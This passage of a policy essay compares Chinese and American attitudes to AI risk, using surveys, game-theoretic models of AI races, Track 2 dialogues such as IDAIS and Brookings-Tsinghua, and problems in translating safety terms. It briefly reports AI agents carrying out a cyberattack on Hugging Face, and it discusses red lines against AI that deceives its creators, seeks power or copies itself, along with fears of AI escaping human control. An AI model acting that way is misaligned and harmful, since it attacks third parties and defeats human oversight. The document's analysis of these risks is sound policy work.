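| Indonesia | Islam | With China, one of the two most excited countries in 2025 |
| Malaysia | Islam, Buddhism | 70% saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2026 |
| India | Hinduism, Islam | Mostly excited |
| Brazil | Christianity | Mostly excited |
| Nigeria | Christianity, Islam | Mostly excited |
| South Korea | Confucianism, Buddhism, Christianity | Stressed usefulness and future applications |
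| United States | Christianity | Mostly worried |

Confucianism and Daoism are not necessary for optimism. A religion that predicts an apocalypse also does not seem to be enough to make people fear machines, since Christianity and Islam both predict one. Excitement did not dominate in South Korea, which shares much of China's philosophical heritage but is much richer.

The pattern fits a country's level of income better than its rate of growth. Brazil and Nigeria both went through recessions in 2016, so recent prosperity alone can't explain their excitement. People in poorer countries may instead hope that AI will help them catch up. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* describes a separate study of 48 countries that asked people to imagine having an AI as their boss. Those in less developed countries were less negative about it. But people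 in East Asia were also mostly trusting, while Europeans and North Americans were worried or neutral, so regional culture may explain some of the differences.

Online panels probably exaggerate how optimistic people in poorer countries are about AI. The panels over-represent young and educated people, and Wang found that such people are more positive about AI everywhere.

If rapid growth led people in China to trust technology, older people, who lived through most of it, should trust AI more than young adults, who have entered a slower economy. In Edelman's poll, the two groups trusted it about equally. But in Britain and the United States, older people trusted AI much less than younger people, so the experience of growth may have offset an effect of age in China.

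Everyday use of AI may also matter. *AI-based interviews and applicant perceptions*, which compares job applicants in China and Pakistan, attributes Chinese goodwill partly to familiarity with mobile payments, facial recognition and other AI services. But in Ge and colleagues' survey, the Chinese participants reported slightly less familiarity with AI than the European Americans did, yet wanted more connection with it.

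### Trust in the state and control of the media

People who trust their government may expect it to deal with dangerous technology. Taiwan is a useful case because it shares much of the mainland's philosophical heritage but has a different political system. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a Taiwanese study in which people with less trust in government and business also tended to trust AI less. Attitudes to AI therefore varied within Taiwan despite shared traditions. The review also reports that people in many countries tend to extend their doubts about national institutions to AI. A survey asking identical questions in Taiwan and on the mainland would better test whether culture explains the differences.

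Trust in the state does not explain everything, since the Beijing students worried about surveillance. Trust may make people more willing to use AI without removing their worries about particular abuses.

Differences that look cultural can also come from institutions. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity* cites a study in which Japanese participants feared losing their jobs to AI less than Swedish participants did, and suggests this is because Japanese employers are less likely to replace workers with AI. The Lowy Institute article on "mission" and "risk" language attributes different rates of AI adoption in China and the West to how clearly governments tell institutions what they may do. It draws on conversations with 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals, in which Western doctors and teachers were unsure which AI tools their employers allowed. The sample is small and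 informal, but such uncertainty could make people cautious even if they do not fear AI.

If China's media controls explain the difference in attitudes, they should affect the Chinese public more than AI researchers, who read foreign papers and can follow foreign debates. This fits the available surveys, which find a large gap in optimism between the Chinese and Western publics but no sign that researchers educated in Asia worry less about catastrophe. The surveys offer only rough support, because the Asian group was not purely Chinese. Censorship also cannot fully explain public optimism, since Brazilians and Indians are enthusiastic about AI without China's media controls.

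### Position in the race

Being behind in AI is unlikely to affect what ordinary people think of chatbots, but it could affect how concerned companies and officials are about AI. If it does, concern in China should rise as Chinese models catch up. Concern has risen as the gap has narrowed. Chinese research on frontier safety has grown, Xi has called for measures against loss of control, and Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights.

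The timing has at least two other explanations. Chinese models became more powerful in absolute terms while they were catching up, and American systems caused alarming incidents over the same period. Capability alone probably doesn't explain the timing, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, when their best models were far weaker than those Chinese companies now release without a framework.

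Comparing Western companies with each other helps to separate the effect of competitive position from that of culture. Mistral, which trails the leading laboratories, and xAI both scored below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Being Western therefore does not guarantee careful safety practice, and companies that are trying to catch up may neglect it wherever they are. But Meta was also behind the leaders and scored higher than every Chinese company, so competitive position does not explain the whole ranking.

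A Chinese laboratory taking the lead would provide a stronger test. If it then began to publish tests for dangerous capabilities, that would suggest it had published none earlier because it was rushing to catch up. If it still published nothing, being behind could no longer be the reason, and Chinese regulation or a different view of the risk would become more likely.

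## How attitudes and beliefs about the rival affect a race

A government deciding whether to hold back its AI developers has to judge how dangerous a race would be and whether its rival would hold back too. Attitudes to AI affect both judgements. China may act differently if its officials fear a catastrophe. American beliefs about what Chinese officials fear may also change what the United States does, even if those beliefs are wrong. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when such beliefs make a race worse.

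### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses how much care to take, from s = 0 (none) to s = 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

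A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The investor Marc Andreessen was roughly at e = 1 when he wrote, in a remark that Transformer quotes, that the greatest single risk of AI was China winning global dominance.

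Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the other team must cut its care to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's care. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is what the team expects if it lets the leader win. So the most care the leader can take without losing its place is

s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is larger than 1).

A close race between bitter rivals is very dangerous. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a care level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead is 0.9, the chance falls to 10%.

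Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that learns it is weak has reason to cut corners, and so does a strong team that learns its rival is close behind. In the last row, where capability matters little compared with cutting corners, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, because some leaders learn that their lead is large enough for them to be careful.

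The information in this model is only about capabilities. All teams agree on how dangerous a given level of carelessness is, so the model cannot show what happens when one side is more afraid than the other. The model includes one attitude, enmity, and reducing enmity lowers the risk or leaves it at zero.

### When a lead does not guarantee victory

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states make the same choice between care and speed. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

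1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m is the race's "decisiveness", or how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

More decisive races, in which a small lead matters more to who wins, are usually more dangerous because cutting a few corners on safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Learning a rival's capability can reduce the danger, since states that find they are far apart compete less, but it can also increase it, since states that find they are close take much less care. The harm outweighs the benefit only when small leads decide the race. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open information becomes more dangerous than secrecy once m, the measure of decisiveness, passes 6.

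They also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, which could happen if both sides run risky experiments along the way. In such a race, each state takes even less care when neither knows its own capability, because it bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

It is unclear how decisive a race for advanced AI would be. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy one another's knowledge. If so, m is low and openness should help. If the first AGI instead improves itself until no rival can catch up, m is very high.

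The two governments may disagree more about how much it matters to build AGI first than about the dangers of AI. Transformer reports that people around the Biden administration came to believe that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. China's main economic planning body, by contrast, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries could gain a great deal from those technologies without being the first to develop them.

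Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how beliefs about a rival can speed up a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this by boasting about production. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But it still built more than 1,000 by 1965, so the mistake cannot explain the whole build-up.

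Accurate information about a rival can also speed up a race. President Eisenhower gave little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then sped up the programme, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe one. If governments respond the same way, one that wrongly believes it is behind should also take more risks. But people playing a short game are only a rough guide to how states behave.

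### How much a gap in attitudes matters

A simpler example shows what happens when two sides disagree about the danger, or only think they do. Each side chooses to race or hold back. Let p be one side's estimate of the chance of catastrophe if both race. The table gives illustrative payoffs for that side, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | 6 | −4 − 50p |
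| This side races | 10 − 50p | 3 − 100p |

A catastrophe costs 100, and one racer creates half as much risk as two. If the rival restrains, racing is better only when 10 − 50p is more than 6, which means p is below 0.08. If the rival races, racing is better only when 3 − 100p is more than −4 − 50p, which means p is below 0.14. So there are three zones:

- **p below 0.08:** racing is always best.
- **p from 0.08 to 0.14:** each side does best to copy the other.
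- **p above 0.14:** restraint is always best.

Both sides do better under mutual restraint than in a race at any value of p, since restraint is worth 6 to each and a race is worth 3 − 100p, which is at most 3. When p is below 0.08 they race anyway, because each would gain by racing while the other held back. An agreement that both could verify and enforce would therefore help even two governments that thought a catastrophe unlikely.

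In the middle zone, the choice depends on trust. At p = 0.12, restraint is better by 2 if the rival also restrains (6 against 4), and worse by 1 if the rival races (−10 against −9). If q is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint pays when 2q is more than 1 − q, so q must be above one-third. The general condition is

q > (7 − 50p)/3.

A side needs less trust in its rival (q) as its fear of catastrophe (p) grows. The required q falls from 83% at p = 0.09 to 17% at p = 0.13.

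Now suppose both sides put the risk of catastrophe from a race at 0.12, but each thinks the other puts it at 0.05. A side that believed 0.05 would always race, so each sets q at zero and races too. Both end up with −9 when they could have had 6. They may never discover the mistake, because each sees the other racing, as it expected.

Correcting one side's mistake would not be enough. If the United States learned that China believed 0.12, but knew that China still thought Americans believed 0.05, it would expect China to race and would race too. Both sides have to know each other's views, and each has to know that the other knows.

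A real difference in attitudes matters only if it puts the two sides in different zones. Both sides race if their estimates are 0.01 and 0.07, and both restrain if their estimates are 0.15 and 0.40. But if their estimates are 0.07 and 0.09, raising the lower one by 0.02 makes mutual restraint possible. The example of the two sides at 0.12 shows that an imagined difference can do as much damage as a real one.

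(The regional medians for extinction risk in the 2023 survey of AI researchers happen to fall on either side of 0.08. That means nothing, because the payoffs are invented and the survey did not ask about a race.)

The thresholds also depend on how much each side wants to win. If racing alone were worth 8 − 50p instead of 10 − 50p, the lower threshold would fall from 0.08 to 0.04. A government that treats AI like electricity might therefore choose not to race even if it worried less about catastrophe than its rival.

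### When each side can react

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds three similar zones in a more realistic model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, holding development to the pace of safety research is stable and unrestrained racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

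The middle zone, where the outcome depends on expectations, runs from a risk level of (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. The zone is therefore (1 − g)β wide, so it is wider when a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits more.

Secrecy has a different effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn about a rival, and the threat of a response discourages cheating. If firms can hide new AI models for a while before releasing them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose once and cannot react, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how close the race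 is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Greater fear of disaster can prolong a race rather than restrain it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers dangers that remain after everyone stops developing AI. If that background danger is higher, firms race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. They stop only if they think further progress would add to the danger, so a firm that expects disaster whatever happens has little reason to slow down.

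These models assume that everyone has the same estimate of the risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for instance, countries choose between a complete pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but the surveys of researchers described earlier found that estimates vary widely.

### Whether the race is a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that China was not racing towards AGI. In The Wire China, they concluded that the real race was between American companies. They wrote that the companies used the threat of Chinese AGI to justify this race and to ask for more energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because acting on it could make it come true.

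Yi-Ling Liu, who has written a paper with him on the subject, gives examples in Transformer:

- In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm warned that a proposed California law requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
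- OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

These examples show that companies profit from the idea of a race, but that doesn't make the idea false. Liu accepts that some of the people who promote it are sincere. She acknowledges that some heads of Chinese companies want AGI, but says they spend far less on it than their American competitors. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. However, a shortage of money and chips could also explain the lower spending.

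The story of a race for permanent dominance may also be a poor description of Washington's views. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. Coming second in that competition for customers is much less frightening than coming second in a race for permanent dominance.

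The academic article *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that the language of an AI arms race draws on anti-Chinese racial rhetoric. If so, some Americans may accept claims about Chinese intentions on less evidence than they otherwise would.

Those who favour racing usually argue that China would race whatever the United States did, according to *counter considerations on ai arms races*, an online post that examines their case. In the worked example, this is true only if China's estimate of the danger is below 0.08. If the estimate is between 0.08 and 0.14, China would race because the United States was racing, and would stop if it expected the United States to stop. China would race in both cases as long as the United States did, so its current behaviour cannot show which case is true. A limited American slowdown that China could verify would be a better test, but a risky one if the advocates of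 racing are right.

### What American security practitioners believe

The United States could also be misjudged. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 people on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% were current or former US government employees, including retired generals and former White House officials. The study was partly inspired by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1976 that many conflicts arise from how leaders perceive one another rather than from real clashes of interest.

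A Chinese planner might expect this group to favour racing, but many of its members were worried:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China? | 54% said yes |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2050? | About a quarter said 10% or more |
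| How does the risk of catastrophe compare with the most you would accept? | 61% put it at or above their own limit |

The 61% includes people whose estimate exactly matched their limit, so it does not mean that 61% found the risk unacceptable. But only about a quarter put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, so many of the 61% must have thought a catastrophe fairly unlikely and been willing to accept very little risk.

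The respondents disagreed about what to do. In their written answers, some emphasised winning the competition, while others wanted to move resources into "arms control" measures even if that made American AI less capable. Their most common fear was misuse of AI by adversaries, which 72% ranked among the top three threats. Someone with that fear could support an agreement with China or want to stay ahead of it.

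The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional contacts and asked participants to suggest others. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the petition against superintelligence, supported the work. But the same people might be more worried now, because the survey closed on 15 July, just before the attack on Hugging Face became public.

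The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, so at least half thought it more likely not to happen. Tkeshelashvili, quoted in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), exaggerated this result by saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen.

None of these figures shows what the practitioners think Chinese officials believe, which matters as much in the worked example as the practitioners' own estimate of the danger. A survey could ask officials in each country to estimate the chance of catastrophe and then guess the other side's answer. If the officials answered honestly, comparing the guesses with the actual answers would show whether the gap was imaginary.

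### Suspicion of each other's motives

Knowing what a rival says about the dangers of AI helps only if its statements are believable. Chinese state media and some others in the country suspect that Western warnings about AI are meant to hold China back.

They have some grounds for this. In 2024 Amodei described an "entente strategy", under which democratic allies would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they moved towards democracy, or face a militarily superior alliance. Transformer also reports that Jason Matheny, an official involved in the 2022 chip controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Someone can sincerely fear AI and also want the United States to control it, so this doesn't show that concern about safety was a pretext. But an official in Beijing would find it hard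 to separate the two motives.

American policy has also limited cooperation with Chinese safety institutions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of AI safety institutes excluded Chinese members, and that the US government put BAAI, the host of the Beijing conference Knight attended, on a trade blacklist.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed Chinese-educated researchers in 2019, before the chip controls, and found little sign that they distrusted Western companies. Distrust of the West may have grown since the controls, or may be stronger among Chinese officials than among researchers.

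Americans have similar suspicions about China. After Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation at an event with two Chinese scientists, the head of an advocacy group funded by Meta said that American lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

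A small calculation shows how suspicion can block restraint. Suppose China believes p = 0.12, so it will hold back only if it thinks the United States is at least one-third likely to do the same. It starts at 20%. A United States that really meant to hold back would issue public warnings about AI with a probability of 90%. If a United States determined to win would do so only 20% of the time, hearing the warnings raises China's estimate to

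(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 53%,

which is enough for restraint. But if China thinks a determined competitor would issue the same warnings 80% of the time, in the hope of slowing China down, its estimate rises only to 22%, and it races. The warnings and the danger are the same in both cases. The difference is how useful China thinks the warnings would be to a rival that didn't mean them.

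Talk of winning can also weaken advocates of caution on the other side. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but if Chinese advocates of caution lose influence because the United States has announced a race, China becomes more like the rival that Americans expected.

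## Unofficial dialogues and problems of translation

Two governments might race only because each wrongly thinks the other is unconcerned, and meetings between their experts could correct that mistake. Such meetings also help show how far attitudes really differ, because a disagreement that disappears once people explain themselves was probably a misunderstanding. Most are Track 2 talks, which involve private experts but not governments.

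### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the first meeting to 18–20 October, about two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. Participants have met four more times and signed a joint statement at each meeting. The table follows the organisers' summaries in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

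| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled frontier AI | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
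| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines | International emergency agreements, assurances of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | Tests before release, delays where necessary, restricted access to the most dangerous models |

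Yao, Bengio and Russell signed all five statements. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu (Z.ai), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed the Beijing statement, but IDAIS lists no signatories to it from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two statements. The Beijing list is some evidence against the view that Chinese companies care less about extreme risks, although a meeting in Beijing was easier for Chinese executives to attend.

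On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an organiser's account, but enthusiasm falls short of a commitment. Chinese guidance has since moved closer to the red lines, most clearly in version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The scientists may have influenced its drafters, or both groups may have read the same research.

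Laboratories have shown little sign of treating the lines as limits. The Shanghai Innovation Institute's system for designing neural networks came at least close to autonomous improvement, and OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Because there is no agreement on how little human involvement makes improvement "autonomous", a laboratory can plausibly deny having crossed that line. Participants in Venice tried to deal with this by proposing that developers should have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which prints the statement, includes a proposal to make market access depend on compliance.

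By the London meeting, the signatories had put loss of control at the end of their statement, among the later dangers for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. They predicted that non-state actors with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They also thought delaying release was especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterward. Four months later, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, though the company could have recognized the model's hacking ability without the London statement.

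### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a narrower dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the English edition of the Tsinghua essays mentioned earlier. *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (Brookings, 2025) is a transcript of a public event where several participants explained how the dialogue works.

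Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other, including some on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, one of the dialogue's founders, considered those the most useful. Each team learned from them that the other knew how AI could go wrong, so neither side could cite the other's supposed ignorance as a reason to cut corners. Meserole said this helped both teams answer people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready.

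The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI weapon caused an accident and nobody could tell whose it was. Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone kept returning to the need for human control.

By April 2024 the two teams had agreed that AI weapons should follow the laws of war and operate under human oversight, and that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons (Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*). Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the nuclear principle that November. Participants are proud of the endorsement, but the principle had been US policy since 2022, so any influence the dialogue had was probably on the Chinese side. The participants don't explain in their accounts how the idea reached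 Xi.

The clearest disagreement was about AGI. Ryan Hass of Brookings found the Chinese participants more sceptical about when, and whether, it would arrive. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that Chinese tradition treats intelligence as endless learning from experience, which makes a finished AGI harder to imagine. She also gave a practical reason, that many Chinese companies concentrate on applications.

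In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, another Chinese participant, notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both recently discussed AGI in public. She treats this as a sign that the two countries are converging. If she is right, much of the gap closed within two years, and inherited ideas about intelligence cannot explain that change.

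Different definitions may also explain some of the gap. At the Brookings event, Schneider described AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human thinking, and worried that it would replace human decisions about war. In the Tsinghua essays, Lu defines it as a system that can learn, reason and adapt across different fields. A system could meet Lu's definition and still be worse at military strategy than a human general.

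### Senator Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders brought together four scholars at the US Capitol to discuss the dangers of uncontrolled AI. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined by video from China, while Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist David Krueger attended in person. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, found the discussion sound and well informed but a little unspecific.

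The panel adds little independent evidence that Chinese and American experts agree, because three of the four panelists had already signed IDAIS statements. It was more unusual as a political event, since Chinese experts rarely address an audience at the Capitol. Two weeks later, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Nothing suggests that the panel affected their summit, although Wong places the two events side by side. Leaders plan summits well in advance. The panel's most visible effect was the accusation, described earlier, that American lawmakers were falling for Chinese propaganda.

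### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Chinese speakers can often tell the intended meaning from context, but a translator into English has to choose. If a Chinese official offers to cooperate on 人工智能安全, an American who reads "AI safety" may expect talks about systems that escape control. One who reads "AI security" may expect talks about hacking, espionage or threats to the state. The official may have meant all of these. Version 3.0 of the governance framework covers both deceptive models and foreign export controls. Both are natural topics for a document about AI *anquan*, although the combination would be strange in one about AI safety.

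Tsinghua AIR published a Chinese version of the London statement in which 安全 appears in the terms for safety research, national security, cybersecurity and even "memory-safe" programming languages. The Chinese text also uses 生物安全 for both biosafety, which usually means preventing accidents with germs, and biosecurity, which means preventing theft and deliberate misuse. A promise to improve 生物安全 could therefore commit a government to fitting better air filters in its laboratories, keeping terrorists out of them, or both.

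Adding a second word does not always make a term clear. Xiao quotes Xi's July speech in English as calling for AI that is "secure and controllable". In earlier Chinese technology policy, that phrase often referred to hardware and software that foreigners could not spy on or cut off. Xi evidently meant more than independence from foreign suppliers, because he went on to say that AI must always remain under human control, but a reader could not be sure of this from the phrase alone.

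Other terms cause different problems:

- **Loss of control** is 失控, an everyday word that also describes a skidding car or an unruly crowd. A speaker who uses it may mean a superintelligence that nobody can stop, or a chatbot that has started insulting customers.
- **Alignment** is 对齐, which literally means lining things up. As in English, the word leaves open whose values or wishes the AI should match. A Chinese engineer could use it for training a model to avoid deception or to refuse political questions.
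- **AGI** is 通用人工智能, the term whose second meaning, general-purpose AI, caused the dispute over the five-year plan.

Good translators can catch most of these, but they also make mistakes. The English text of the London statement warns that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably an error, but another difference would matter in a treaty. In English, the signatories define non-state actors to include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI. The Chinese text defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks hospitals on a government's orders would fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

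### What the glossary settled

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams noticed the language problem early and decided to write a glossary. Each side wrote its own, although news reports describe the glossary as shared. The American experts published theirs, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each side then defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025)).

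For the first six terms, which included autonomous weapons and lethality, the teams deliberately compared definitions their governments had already published instead of looking for the weakest wording both could accept. Dong said at the Brookings event that the exercise helped them see where their perceptions of risk diverged.

In the American definition, loss of control is a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, whether because of misalignment or because the system can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself. The definition is clear, and a Chinese reader who knows it will not think the term refers to a chatbot being rude.

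The definition of existential risk is much less helpful. It covers any event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or immediately make at least half of global infrastructure unusable, even temporarily. Under this definition, a cyberattack that shut down half the world's infrastructure for a day would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Researchers who answer surveys about existential risk are usually thinking of extinction. A Chinese official who used the glossary to interpret American warnings about AI would therefore misunderstand many of them.

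The American glossary has no entries for AGI, alignment or AI safety, the terms that cause the most confusion in debates about frontier models. It also describes all its definitions as unofficial. The glossaries have revealed some differences, mostly in military language, but negotiators would still have to agree on a single text.

### Whether the participants are representative

Sceptics can object that people who attend a meeting about extreme risks from AI already worry about them, and that those who disagree with a consensus statement don't sign it. The agreement at IDAIS is therefore good evidence that worried scientists in the two countries worry about similar things, but not evidence of how many scientists are worried.

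This objection applies less to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, whose organisers looked for experts in AI and national security. The participants disagreed about AGI, as one would expect in a less like-minded group, but both teams wanted humans to control military AI. Xiao (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading, whatever their politics. She helps to run the dialogue and has an interest in its success, as do the Americans who praise it.

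The participants also cannot commit their governments. Some have close ties to government, such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister who signed three IDAIS statements, and Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who leads the American team in the Brookings dialogue. But Kyle Chan, speaking in Washington in October 2026, said serious engagement needs a "green light from the top in China" (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

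Supporters of the meetings reply that unofficial talks on nuclear weapons gave officials ideas, words and contacts that they later used. The Beijing signatories made this comparison, writing that scientific and governmental coordination had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The best-known example is Pugwash, a series of conferences that brought Soviet and Western scientists together from 1957. Its influence is fairly well documented. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to trace how such contacts affected Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence. The contacts worked when Soviet scientists had access to leaders who were willing to listen, and it is uncertain whether Chinese scientists have such access today.

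The evidence on vocabulary is weaker. Xiao told the Brookings event that her team was encouraged by a glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022 after ten years of discussion. But governments wrote that glossary, so it is not an example of private experts' work leading to official agreement. American and Chinese scientists did publish a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms in 2008, which shows that private experts can agree on terms but not that officials later used them.

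### Misunderstanding or disagreement

In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Zeng Yi and colleagues published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. The paper argued that people often underestimate how much of the mistrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement, and that countries can cooperate on practical matters without agreeing on abstract values. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh both later signed IDAIS statements.

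The memos on how AI fails fit the claim about misunderstanding well. Each team could have wrongly assumed that the other didn't know about the dangers, and the memos, a few pages long, helped prevent that. The nuclear principle fits the claim about practical cooperation, since two governments with very different political values accepted the same rule.

Clearing up a misunderstanding can reveal a disagreement. The American glossary describes trustworthy AI as AI that aligns with "core values in society". A Chinese regulator could accept this definition while having in mind a model that refuses to criticise the Communist Party. The two sides would then seem to agree until they discussed which values they meant.

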